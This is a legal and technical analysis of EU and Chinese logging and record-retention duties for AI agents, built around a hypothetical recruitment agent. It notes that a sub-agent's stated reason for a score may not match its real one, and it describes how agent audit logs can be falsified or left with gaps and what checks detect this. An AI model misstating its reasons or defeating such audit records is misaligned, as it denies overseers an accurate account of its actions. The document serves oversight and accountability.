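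A general AI law is further away. The national legislature included AI legislation in its plans for 2025 and 2026. On 8 May, the day the Agent Opinions came out, the State Council released a plan to speed up comprehensive AI legislation. Legal 500 reports that no official draft has appeared. Chinese academics have written several drafts, but these have no legal force.

### Identity codes for agents

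On 26 June 2026 China's market regulator released a set of national standards documents called *Artificial Intelligence – Agent Interconnection*. They describe how agents from different developers can identify themselves, find each other, state what they can do, exchange messages and call tools. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that they aim to create a unified identity system for all agents. An agent's identity code could help an investigator determine which of several agents sent a request, but it would not show why the agent sent it.

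The documents are numbered GB/Z 185-2026. The Z means they are "guiding technical documents", as 马 explains in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*. They are neither mandatory GB standards nor ordinary GB/T recommendations, so a developer does not break the law merely by ignoring them. Legal 500 concludes from the series that companies must now build permission management, behaviour auditing and traceability into their agents. That is sensible advice, particularly for finance and healthcare, but it overstates the legal effect of guidance.

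A guiding document can gain force when a regulator refers to it in a licensing process. On 6 November the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a notice on agent devices, which 周 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, describes as phones, tablets, wearables and other telecommunications devices with a preinstalled agent. These devices need a network-access licence, and the ministry has added agent checks to the licence testing.

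每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reproduces much of the operative wording. Manufacturers must (须) test whether the agent and device work together properly. They must also assess the risk that fraudsters could exploit the device, report major changes to the ministry and have the device tested again. The wording on identity codes is weaker, saying that agents on the device should have a unique code "with reference to" (应参考) the interconnection standards. This leaves some room to depart from their details, but a manufacturer that supplied no code would put its licence at considerable risk.

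Press reports differ on how strictly the notice regulates agents calling third-party apps. 周 writes that the ministry will encourage app developers to declare whether they consent to such calls. 李 (2026), in *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代*, reports a ban on calls without the developer's electronically signed authorisation. A company that makes phone agents should plan for the stricter version. Both report that manufacturers must prepare a plan before they upgrade agents on devices already in use, and 李 adds that they must submit it to the ministry in advance.

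Like the Agent Opinions, the notice is not legislation, but it has more practical force because the ministry controls a licence that manufacturers need. It also covers agents that users download themselves. According to 李, app stores may not offer versions incompatible with the user's device. The notice probably does not cover a recruitment agent that runs on a company's servers rather than on a phone or tablet.

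### The industry pact

Two days before the device notice, twenty organisations launched a self-discipline pact on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. 科技日报's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) names Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba and Douyin among the founders. A research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the group, so the pact is not purely private. It also follows paragraph 13 of the Agent Opinions, which encourages industry associations and large companies to write such rules.

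ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the voluntary pact's eight commitments, which include trust mechanisms, security, internal governance and user protection. The pact's founders promised to carry them out first and to accept supervision by industry associations and the public. ChinaTechNews also says the pact is meant to set national standards, but only the state's standards authority can issue those. The published commitments, such as "refining internal oversight", are too general for an outsider to tell easily whether a company has broken one.

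### The recruitment agent in Suzhou

Suppose Maasvliet's agent handles an application for a technician's job in Suzhou as it handled Ines Duarte's in Rotterdam. The PIPL applies from the moment the agent opens the CV. Article 8 requires Maasvliet to ensure the quality of personal information and to avoid harming people through inaccurate or incomplete data. If the agent marked the applicant down because of a namesake's web page, Maasvliet would have a problem under Article 8 even if no measure on AI applied.

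The web search creates another problem even if the agent finds the right person. Article 27 allows companies to handle, within reasonable limits, information that is already public, but they need the person's consent if this has a major impact on their rights and interests. Losing a job opportunity is arguably such an impact. Maasvliet should either ask applicants for consent before the search or switch the search off.

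Most of the departmental measures probably do not apply to Maasvliet, because it uses the agent to fill its own vacancies. It is less clear whether they apply to Shortlane. Shortlane sells to companies, and only their recruiters operate the agent, which suggests that it does not provide generative AI to the public. But applicants receive letters that the model wrote, and a regulator could see those applicants as members of the public. The case for that view would be stronger if Shortlane added an AI interviewer that spoke to applicants online in a synthetic voice, and the deep synthesis and labelling measures would then probably apply too.

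If Shortlane opened a job board that recommended vacancies, both the measures on recommendation algorithms and the labour ministry's provisions on online recruitment would apply. Shortlane may already need an ethics committee if it develops its agent in China.

It is unclear which tier of the Agent Opinions would apply to the agent. Their paragraph on human resources covers public employment services, skills training, social insurance and unpaid wages, but not private hiring. Shortlane could argue that its product is office software. A regulator could reply that the tiers also depend on potential impact, and that rejecting thousands of applicants has more impact than arranging meetings. The classification has no direct legal consequence yet, because neither tier creates duties for Shortlane.

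Maasvliet can act before regulators decide. For example, it could require in its purchase contract that the orchestrator and the scoring sub-agent each have an identity code that follows GB/Z 185-2026. The contract would then bind Shortlane, although the standard alone does not.

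## What records must be kept, and for how long?

The AI Act and China's Cybersecurity Law both require logs to be kept for at least six months. The AI Act's rule applies to logs of what a high-risk AI system did, while the Chinese rule applies to logs of a computer network. Neither law lists what an AI agent must record.

### Article 12 of the AI Act

Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. This duty concerns how the system is built, so it falls on Shortlane as the provider. Notes that a recruiter types in afterwards would not satisfy it. The entries do not have to be kept for the system's whole lifetime, and Articles 19 and 26 set the storage periods.

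The system doesn't have to record everything. Under paragraph 2, it must be able to record events that are relevant to three purposes, in as much detail as its intended purpose calls for:

- **Finding risks and substantial modifications.** The logs must help to identify situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also help to identify substantial modifications, meaning changes that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affect compliance or alter the intended purpose.
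- **Monitoring after sale.** Shortlane has to collect and review experience from its customers' use of the agent.
- **Monitoring by the deployer.** Maasvliet has to watch how the agent operates, following Shortlane's instructions.

These purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affects. The draft logging standard from CEN/CENELEC is similarly narrow. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough for an authority or the provider to check that the system matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. The agent that rejected Ines Duarte because of another woman's web page might pass both checks, since Shortlane sells it to screen applicants. Logs kept to find risks should contain more. If mixing up two people is a foreseeable error, Shortlane needs a record of which page the agent relied on.

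Substantial modifications are hard to spot in an agent, because its behaviour can change without anyone editing Shortlane's code. Corvane may update its model, or earlier rejections stored in the agent's memory may influence later scores. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. That seems right wherever the drift could affect compliance. If the log recorded the model version, instructions and memory used in each run, Shortlane could at least see when the scores began to shift and what had changed by then.

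Only paragraph 3 lists specific fields, and it covers only remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The logs of such a system must show at least:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended;
- the database against which the system checked its input;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the people who verified the results.

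A railway station that compared thousands of faces with a list of missing persons would therefore not have to log the passers-by who did not match. Leaving them out protects their privacy, but it may prevent an investigator from finding out why the system failed to recognise a missing person.

### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep them too, in both cases "to the extent such logs are under their control". The retention period must suit the system's intended purpose and be at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The Omnibus postponed both duties but did not change their wording, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows.

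The Act does not define control. If the agent runs on Shortlane's servers, Shortlane controls the record of prompts, tool calls and scores, while Maasvliet controls the logs of its own mail system. Each must keep the records it controls. It is less clear who controls entries that Maasvliet can read on a dashboard but cannot export or delete. Corvane may have its own record of every call to its model, but Article 19 does not bind Corvane, because it is not the provider of the recruitment agent. Shortlane would need a contract with Corvane to get access to those records. Under Article 13, Shortlane's instructions must, where relevant, describe how Maasvliet can collect, store and interpret the logs.

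Six months is probably too short for recruitment. Suppose the agent rejects Duarte in January 2028, after the duties have begun to apply, and both companies delete the logs in July. Dutch law generally gives people five years to claim damages, starting when they learn of the damage and who caused it. Discrimination often becomes visible only in figures covering many applicants, which take time to build up.

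The draft standard from CEN/CENELEC also points to a longer period. The provider must assess whether any harm it has identified would be irreversible and, if so, keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Losing a job to another applicant is arguably irreversible, because the employer has filled the post by the time anyone finds the mistake. The draft may still change, but Shortlane would be wise to plan to keep its logs for more than six months.

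Banks and other financial institutions that must follow EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law. A bank that screens applicants with AI should therefore check that law as well as the six-month minimum.

Documents about the system last much longer than records of its use. Under Article 18, the provider must keep these for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service:

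- the technical documentation, which shows how the system meets the Act's requirements;
- the documentation on its quality management system;
- the EU declaration of conformity;
- any decisions by outside assessment bodies, and records of the changes they approved.

Shortlane must write the technical documentation before it sells the agent and keep it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, but they must keep it for the same period. The ten-year duty does not apply to Maasvliet. In 2033 an investigator could therefore read in detail how Shortlane designed and tested the scoring, but might find no record of anyone the agent scored in 2028.

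### What Article 12 leaves open

Article 12 does not prescribe a log format, so Shortlane may use a database or plain text files. Its logs may also identify an application by a different number from the one Maasvliet uses. Matching the two sets of records could then take an investigator days.

Article 12 also does not specify how detailed the logs must be. A single entry reading "application received, scored 5.4, rejected" would be automatic and time-stamped, and so would a separate entry for each of the six steps between 02:09 and 02:14. The single entry probably falls short because it omits the web search, which is the most likely source of error.

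The AI Act also does not require logs to be tamper-proof. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, which may cover an attacker who edits the logs. It does not cover edits by Shortlane or Maasvliet, who would have the most to gain from changing an entry after a complaint.

The status of a model's reasoning text is the least certain. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or request a tool. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog, includes this text in its log format, next to prompts and tool calls. Shortlane could argue that reasoning is part of the model's computation and not an event. An authority could reply that a sentence such as "the candidate appears to have left the trade" is the earliest sign of the mix-up, so it is relevant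 to finding risks.

The authority's argument is stronger where the reasoning text shows an error that the other entries would not. But a duty to store all reasoning text would go too far. The text may include speculation about an applicant's health or pregnancy, and a log would preserve it for months. Some model suppliers provide only a summary of the reasoning, so Shortlane may not have the full text. Until there is official guidance, Shortlane should decide which reasoning text to keep when it does its risk assessment, and record why.

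### The logging standards

Two standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, are due to fill in some of this detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act.

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 circulated for comment, *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025), describes what a log entry can contain: a time, a source, an event type, data and a severity level. For the search in Duarte's case, the entry might show 02:11, the orchestrator, "web search", the query with its results, and low severity. The draft also lists communication between a system and its components, and the use of external data, as possible sources of log information. This suits agents well because it covers both tool calls and handovers to sub-agents.

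But the draft does not require a particular data structure. Companies choose which events to log according to risk, and must explain their criteria in the technical documentation. They must also justify how accurate their timestamps are and specify what happens if the log runs out of memory. The drafters acknowledge that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and that logging costs money and can slow the system down.

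VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, describes three kinds of trigger for a log entry: normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Operational triggers include user requests, software errors and unusual inputs, while automated monitoring covers signs of bias and gradual changes in the model's performance. The summary gives the most detail on errors, for which the system should record the failed operation, any retries and the steps towards recovery. These error records would help if the mail server were down, but not if the agent successfully sent a letter based on the wrong person's profile.

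The European draft has a broader concept of an event, which includes an expected change that does not happen. An example would be when the recruitment platform that Privacy International tested failed to reject applicants below the cut-off. Providers would also have to keep reassessing which events to log. However, the draft's examples are mostly technical, such as sensor readings, processor load and changes in accuracy, so a provider of agents would have to work out how they apply to a chain of tool calls.

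Smith reported that the international standard had reached its final draft by June 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute, refers to the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that ISO and IEC have since published it. The page still marks the version for adoption in Europe as a final draft. The European draft from CEN/CENELEC is expected to be published on 30 May 2027. Shortlane can already build to the international text, but doing so would not give it a presumption of compliance.

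### Log and record periods in China

Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law (Article 21 before the January 2026 amendment) requires network operators to monitor and record network operations and security incidents, and to keep the relevant network logs for at least six months. Maasvliet's Suzhou office could probably meet this duty with ordinary login and firewall records. Those would show that the agent connected to the mail server at 02:14, but not whom it rejected or why.

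The measures on recommendation algorithms require providers to keep network logs as the law prescribes, and the deep synthesis measures contain a similar duty. Neither sets its own period, so the six-month period applies. The labelling measures set a period for AI-generated content supplied without a visible label. A provider may supply such content at a user's request if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, but it must then keep logs, including information on who received the content, for at least six months.

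The labelling measures also require hidden identifiers in a file's metadata, which Legal 500 describes as a way to trace content as it spreads. An identifier can help show which service produced a letter, but it does not record the steps that led to the letter. All three sets of measures would matter mainly if Shortlane offered an online service to applicants.

The longer Chinese periods come from rules on personal data. Under Article 55 of the PIPL, Maasvliet must carry out an impact assessment before it uses personal information for automated decisions or entrusts that information to another company. The assessment must cover whether the processing is lawful and necessary, how it affects applicants, and whether the safeguards are adequate for the risk. Article 56 requires Maasvliet to keep the assessment report and "records of processing" for at least three years.

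It is unclear how detailed these records of processing must be. A general description of what the agent does with CVs may be enough. But if "records of processing" covers each automated decision, Maasvliet would have to keep records of individual rejections in Suzhou for six times the AI Act's minimum period. The article comes directly after the list of situations that need an assessment, which suggests that a general description is enough, but a careful employer would keep at least the outcome of each decision.

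The *Regulations on Network Data Security Management*, in force since January 2025, require a company that provides personal information to another data handler, or entrusts one with processing it, to keep records of this for at least three years. If Maasvliet sends applicants' CVs to Shortlane, it needs a record of what it sent and for what purpose. If Shortlane opened a job board in China, the labour ministry's provisions on online recruitment would also require it to keep vacancy and service information for three years.

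None of these periods is specific to agents. Paragraph 7 of the Agent Opinions only encourages the authorities and industry to explore verifiable and traceable mechanisms for agents' behaviour in key uses. It doesn't specify which fields to record or how long to keep them. In its commentary, Geopolitechs expects that even a general office agent may need logging.

### Keeping logs while limiting personal data

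The log of Duarte's rejection may contain her CV, her score and a web page about another woman, who never applied to Maasvliet. An investigator would want the complete log kept for as long as possible. But under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires.

The AI Act does not fully resolve this conflict. It leaves the GDPR unaffected, and its six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. But the GDPR sets no general storage period in months that could replace the minimum. The most plausible reading is that the AI Act gives companies a legal basis for keeping the logs it requires, while the GDPR limits how much personal data those logs contain and how long companies may keep them beyond the required period.

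Article 12 doesn't list the fields a recruitment agent must log, so Maasvliet can't be sure which data the duty covers. It may breach the AI Act by logging too little, or the GDPR by logging too much. The Dutch data protection authority advises employers to delete applicants' data within four weeks of the end of the hiring procedure, or within about a year if the applicant agrees to longer storage. This advice is not a law that "provides otherwise", so it does not shorten the six months for required logs. But it suggests that Maasvliet should not keep a full copy of every CV in the log unless it needs to.

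Deletion can also harm the applicant. If Duarte plans to sue, she may want Maasvliet to keep her data. Article 18 of the GDPR allows her to demand that it keep data it no longer needs if she needs them for a legal claim. She has to ask before the company deletes the log, so she has to learn in time that the log exists. If she instead asks Maasvliet to erase her data, it may refuse for as long as the law requires it to keep the log.

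The PIPL creates a similar conflict but has a clearer rule for resolving it. Article 19 limits storage to the shortest time necessary, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. The Cybersecurity Law's six-month retention requirement clearly falls under that exception. Under Article 47, a company that no longer needs personal information but must still keep it may only store and protect it. After filling the vacancy in Suzhou, Maasvliet could therefore keep the required logs but could not use them to improve the scoring of future applicants.

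Companies can reduce the conflict in both jurisdictions by deciding separately what to record, who may see it and when to delete it. Several measures would help Maasvliet:

- **Refer to documents without copying them.** The log can contain the CV's file number and a hash, a short code computed from the file. If Duarte later produces her own copy, the hash shows whether the agent read the same version.
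- **Save only what the agent used.** For the web page, this could be the address, the time and the sentence about leaving the trade. The rest of the other woman's profile can stay out of the log.
- **Replace names with codes.** A separate, restricted file links the codes to people. The log still contains personal data, because Maasvliet can identify the applicants, but a technician who investigates a fault does not have to see their names.
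- **Use different periods.** Maasvliet can keep times, tool calls and outcomes for longer than the text of prompts, and suspend deletion when someone complains.

Each measure also removes some evidence. A hash cannot show what a CV said if nobody has kept a copy. Saving only a sentence from a profile may lose the photograph or birthplace that would have proved the profile belonged to someone else. Maasvliet should therefore keep the documents behind each rejection in a store that few employees can open, for at least as long as an applicant might realistically challenge the decision.

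The international ISO/IEC draft supports this approach by allowing logging software to filter or redact data before storing them. VDE reports that the draft includes user identities only where privacy permits. The Agent Opinions suggest blockchains for traceability, but their entries are hard to delete, so a company that uses one should put only hashes on it and keep the personal data elsewhere.

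### Recorders in self-driving cars

The rules for automated cars show how precise a logging duty can be. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's input, and the EU uses it when approving such vehicles. It requires a recorder that makes an entry whenever one of a fixed list of events occurs. The events include:

- the system switching on or off, including when the driver overrides it by steering, braking or accelerating;
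- the system asking the driver to take over;
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre;
- a detected collision;
- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle.

Each entry must contain the type of event, the reason where appropriate, the date, and the time to the second, accurate to within one second. The recorder must also identify the software version. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones. The data must survive a serious crash, be readable through a standard interface and be protected against manipulation.

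The EU's General Safety Regulation separately requires new cars to have an event data recorder, which stores information such as speed and braking from shortly before a collision until just after it. The recorder must anonymise the data and may not store the last four digits of the vehicle identification number, which help identify the individual car. The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles have their own list of events to record.

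China's mandatory standard GB 44497-2024, in force since January 2026, takes a similar approach for cars with automated driving. The recorder makes time-stamped entries when, for example, the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or starts a manoeuvre to minimise risk. For collisions and collision risks, it stores data over a period of time, including the vehicle's movement and surroundings and the state of the driving system. The stored data must survive a crash and a loss of power.

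UN Regulation 157 leaves storage periods to national law. Germany's road traffic act requires the holder of data on switches between driver and system to delete them after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. This is a useful model for agents. Logs of routine decisions could expire after a fixed time, with a longer period for any decision that someone complains about.

Lawmakers could be precise about cars because a car has a limited number of controls, and investigators mostly want to know who was driving and what happened before a crash. An agent may gain a new tool every month, and its mistakes take many forms. Still, some events are common to almost all agents, such as tool calls, requests for approval, overrides and stops. A short mandatory list of these would have given Shortlane a clearer starting point than Article 12 does, without fixing every field in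 advance.

### Periods for the recruitment agent

Maasvliet should not apply the longest period to all its records in both cities, because keeping every Rotterdam log for three years just because some Chinese records must be kept that long would be hard to justify under the GDPR. The table assumes that Shortlane runs the agent on its own servers and that Maasvliet's Suzhou office operates a network in China. The AI Act duties apply from 2 December 2027, and only to versions of the agent that the exemption for older systems does not cover.

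| Duty | Holder | Minimum period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent's logs of prompts, tool calls and scores | Shortlane | Six months, or longer if the intended purpose requires it | AI Act, Article 19 |
| Keep the agent's logs on Maasvliet's own systems | Maasvliet | Six months, or longer if the intended purpose requires it | AI Act, Article 26(6) |
| Keep technical and quality management documentation and the declaration of conformity | Shortlane | Ten years after the agent goes on the market or into service | AI Act, Article 18 |
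| Keep network logs in Suzhou | Maasvliet | Six months | Cybersecurity Law, Article 23 |
| Keep the impact assessment and records of processing for Suzhou applicants | Maasvliet | Three years | PIPL, Article 56 |
| Keep records of Suzhou applicants' data sent to Shortlane | Maasvliet | Three years | Regulations on Network Data Security Management, Article 12 |
| Keep logs of AI-generated content supplied without a visible label | Shortlane, if the labelling measures cover its service | Six months | Labelling measures, Article 9 |
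| Make the agent's behaviour verifiable and traceable | No company yet | None | Agent Opinions, paragraph 7 |

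## What must an agent record for its actions to be reconstructed?

Article 12 of the AI Act leaves open which events to log, so Shortlane has to draw up its own list. A good way to start is to go through the parts of the agent and ask what could change its next step. A new model version, a web page, a stored memory or a recruiter's approval could each do so, and any of them may be the cause if a decision turns out to be wrong.

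The log should also show how one step led to the next. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that a violation often lies in a sequence of steps, even if the agent had permission for each one. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a customer database and to send emails, but doing one after the other could leak the customers' data. The agent that rejected Ines Duarte also had permission for every step. Nannini and colleagues therefore expect a log to show, for example, what information from step 3 influenced the decision at step 7. In April 2026 they judged that none of the common agent frameworks kept records good enough for Article 12.

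### Events for each part of an agent

No law requires the whole of this list, which combines fields from several technical proposals.

| Part | Event | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model and instructions | A run starts, or either of them changes | Model version requested and actually used; versions of the instructions, job criteria and harness |
| Input | The agent reads a document, web page or message | Source, time, hash of the content, and the tool call that fetched it |
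| Memory | The agent reads, writes or shortens its memory | The entry, its original source, and anything the agent dropped |
| Tools | The model requests a tool call | Tool, arguments, and the result or reason for refusal |
| Permissions | The harness checks a permission | Who granted it, for what purpose, until when, and whether it is still valid |
| Other agents | One agent hands a task to another or returns a result | Both agents' identities, the task, the data and permissions passed on, and the result |
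| People | Someone approves, changes, refuses or stops an action | Who did so and when, the exact action, and the information on the person's screen |
| Errors | A step fails, or the harness rejects the model's output | The failed step, the error and any retries |

Kainan and Hershman propose a log format with separate fields for the model requested and the model used. This is useful because Shortlane may request a model by its general name and receive whichever dated version Corvane currently runs.

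Memory entries need to include their source. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reports that agents misattribute facts and invent authority when plain-text memories lose their sources. If Shortlane's agent stored only "Duarte left the trade", a later run might treat this as something Duarte herself had told Maasvliet.

Agents also shorten their working text when it gets too long, and may lose instructions in the process. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording which constraints each shortening kept or dropped, with a pointer to the full text. Suppose Maasvliet had told the agent never to reject anyone because of a web page, and the agent dropped this rule halfway through a run. Someone reading a log that contained only the original instructions would wrongly conclude that the rule was still in force.

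An approval record should name the exact action approved and come from the system that grants permission. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao, 2026) describes a fictional firm that says a person approves every external email. Its agent sends an attachment to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the chat window, but the firm's authorisation server, which issues the permissions, has no record of anyone approving that recipient and that attachment. The click shows only that something happened under the user's account.

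Even a log that works well may not show who oversaw the AI system. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed logging software with Article 12 in mind. Its developers could then trace what the AI had done, but the log identified only the customer organisation, not the individual overseeing the system. Identifying individuals would have required changing how users log in and might have conflicted with their privacy. Without names in the log, Maasvliet could not find out which recruiter had approved a rejection.

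Developers may also not log the steps between input and decision. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts assessed documentation of fictional AI systems against the AI Act. In a language model's summary of their comments, the main weakness under Article 12 was that intermediate steps were often not logged. Because the systems were fictional, this does not show how common the problem is in real products.

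### The 02:14 rejection as a log

A log of Duarte's rejection could look like this. The last column lists the earlier entries on which each entry depends.

| No. | Time | Event | Contents | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:09:03 | Run starts | Task T-318; model version; instructions v12; job criteria v4 with a cut-off of 6 | – |
| 2 | 02:10:11 | Tool call: open CV | File number and hash; success | 1 |
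| 3 | 02:11:02 | Tool call: web search | Query; page address; sentence about leaving the trade in 2023; identity not checked | 2 |
| 4 | 02:12:05 | Message to scoring sub-agent | CV and web page; permission to score only | 2, 3 |
| 5 | 02:12:48 | Reply from sub-agent | 5.4 out of 10; two-sentence summary that mentions the web page | 4 |
| 6 | 02:13:10 | Ranking | 5.4 is below 6, so reject | 1, 5 |
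| 7 | 02:13:31 | Draft letter | Hash of the text | 6 |
| 8 | 02:14:06 | Permission check | G-12, "email applicants", from Maasvliet's HR manager; valid; no approval gate; no recruiter signed in | 7 |
| 9 | 02:14:07 | Tool call: send letter | Recipient; hash of the text; accepted by the mail server | 7, 8 |
| 10 | 02:14:08 | Application closed | New status; no message to recruiters | 9 |

An investigator could use this log to answer three questions. If Shortlane had kept only the input and the output (the CV, the score and the letter), the investigator could not answer most of them.

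| Question | Answer from the full log | Answer from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the letter? | The HR manager gave a general permission to email applicants. Nobody approved this letter. | Unknown |
| Which data counted? | The scoring sub-agent received the CV and the web page, and its summary mentions the page. | Only the CV is visible |
| Could a person have stopped it? | There were 36 seconds between the draft and the letter, but no approval gate and no recruiter signed in. | Unknown |

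The missing web page would be the most serious gap in the record. An investigator who saw only a technician's CV and a score of 5.4 might conclude that the model undervalued her experience. Shortlane would then adjust the scoring, and the agent would keep confusing applicants with people who share their names.

Even the full log doesn't show how much the web page lowered the score, though it proves that the page reached the sub-agent. The sub-agent's summary may not give the real reason for the score. The answer to the third question depends on the fact that no recruiter was signed in. Agents don't produce that information in the course of their work, so Shortlane would have to decide in advance to record it.

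### Tying the records together

The ten entries would probably come from several systems. Shortlane's harness would write most of them, the sub-agent might have its own log, and Maasvliet's mail server would record the delivery.

The simplest way to link records across systems is for every system to log the same task identifier, such as T-318. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds two more identifiers to each message between agents, one for the current step and one for the step that called it. An investigator can then start with the letter and work back to the beginning of the run. If the mail server doesn't store these identifiers, the investigator can only match records by time and recipient.

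*Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, proposes sending such audit information with each request so that every system handling the request could log the same identifiers. The draft creates no legal duty, so Shortlane and Maasvliet would have to agree on this themselves.

Shared identifiers show which steps belong together. To show who had the authority to take those steps, the log also needs a delegation chain, which records who passed authority to whom, for which task and until when. In Duarte's case, the chain runs from Maasvliet's HR manager to the orchestrator and then to the scoring sub-agent. No person or agent in the chain should be able to pass on more authority than they received. If the sub-agent had sent a letter itself, the chain would show that it had permission only to score.

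Many companies don't have such a chain. Surapani and colleagues describe an "attribution gap" in which an agent logs in correctly but nobody can trace its action to a task that a person authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions across all their systems to a responsible person.

Each agent in a delegation chain also needs its own identity, which China's new identity codes are meant to provide. If the orchestrator, the sub-agent and a recruiter all use one email account, the mail server can't show which of them sent a letter.

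Companies can add a digital signature to each link in the chain. *Mandato* (2026) proposes signed permissions modelled on the civil-law contract of mandate, whose rules on scope and withdrawal lawyers already know. But as Surapani and colleagues explain, a signature proves only that the holder of a particular key signed, not that this person intended the specific action that followed. The HR manager who signed "email applicants" surely did not intend to reject Duarte because of another woman's career, but a cryptographic record would not show that.

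### How a hash chain works

If Duarte complained, someone at Shortlane might be tempted to remove the web page from entry 3. A hash chain makes such a change visible. It links the entries through their hashes and works like this:

1. The logging software gives each entry a number and writes it in a fixed format.
2. It computes a hash from the entry, its number and the hash of the previous entry, and stores the result with the entry.
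3. It uses that result in the same way when it computes the hash of the next entry.
4. To check the log, an auditor recomputes all the hashes from the first entry onwards. The first one that doesn't match shows where the chain breaks.

If the employee edits entry 3, its hash no longer matches. If he also replaces that hash, entry 4's hash no longer matches, because it was computed from the old one. To hide the edit, he would have to recompute every hash up to entry 10. A computer can do this in almost no time, so a simple hash chain doesn't stop anyone who controls the whole log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system that uses this method, therefore lets operators store the latest hash outside the log. If Shortlane sent Maasvliet the latest hash every night, a rewritten log would no longer match Maasvliet's copy.

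Another defence is to compute the hashes with a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested this in 500 trials on logs of ten entries, and the check detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forged hash. But the attacker in these trials did not have the key, whereas an employee of Shortlane might. The trials deleted entries only from the middle of the log. If someone cuts off the last few entries, the remaining chain is still valid, and an auditor would notice only by comparing it with an outside copy of the latest hash.

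Large logs often use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, level by level, until only one is left. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, a company needs to show only one hash from each level. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured proofs of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, which is fourteen hashes of 32 bytes each. A company can use such a proof to show Duarte her own entry without revealing anyone else's. But Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could rebuild the tree as well.

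Neither overhead nor data protection is a good reason to omit such a chain. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a system in which hash-chained logging added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. At that rate, Duarte's ten entries would add about half a millisecond and five kilobytes. Shortlane can delete personal data without breaking the chain if the chain covers only a hash of the data, as in *aiAuthZ*.

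### What a hash chain can't show

Unless someone has rebuilt it, a valid chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them. The software may still have written false entries or left things out.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an agent's harness write false records as a test. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. The hash chain was valid for all 28 records, because the harness had computed the hashes from the false text.

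Some logs have gaps even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model requested several at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the request nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model were missing tool calls of this kind or one other. Of the 365 unaltered records they checked, only 33 would have misled a reader, but a reader could not tell from a record whether it was one of them.

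Careful reading often fails to reveal that a record has been altered. The researchers changed one detail in each of 115 records and asked language models and people to spot the altered ones. The best model identified about half of them while wrongly suspecting 5% of the originals. Panels of three people identified 37%.

A second, independent record worked much better. Dai and colleagues separately recorded what passed between the harness and the model, then compared that record with the harness's own log. In one set of tests, the comparison revealed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms in 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

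Maasvliet already has a second record of at least one step, because its mail server logs each letter independently of Shortlane. If the server shows 132 letters and the agent's log shows only 131, a letter is missing from the agent's log. The mail server can't confirm the web search or the score, though. Companies should generally keep logs where the agent can't change them, since they may need the logs to find out what the agent did wrong.

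### The interaction-trace gap

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from 2026, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk decisions. Many serious failures, on this view, come from confusion about who is responsible for what, and from oversight that nobody exercises. The paper proposes that logs should also record:

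- when authority passes from one person or system to another;
- the role the system is supposed to have, and the role it has in practice;
- the points at which someone could exercise oversight;
- attempts to correct misunderstandings, and signs that people and the system understand each other;
- who made the final decision.

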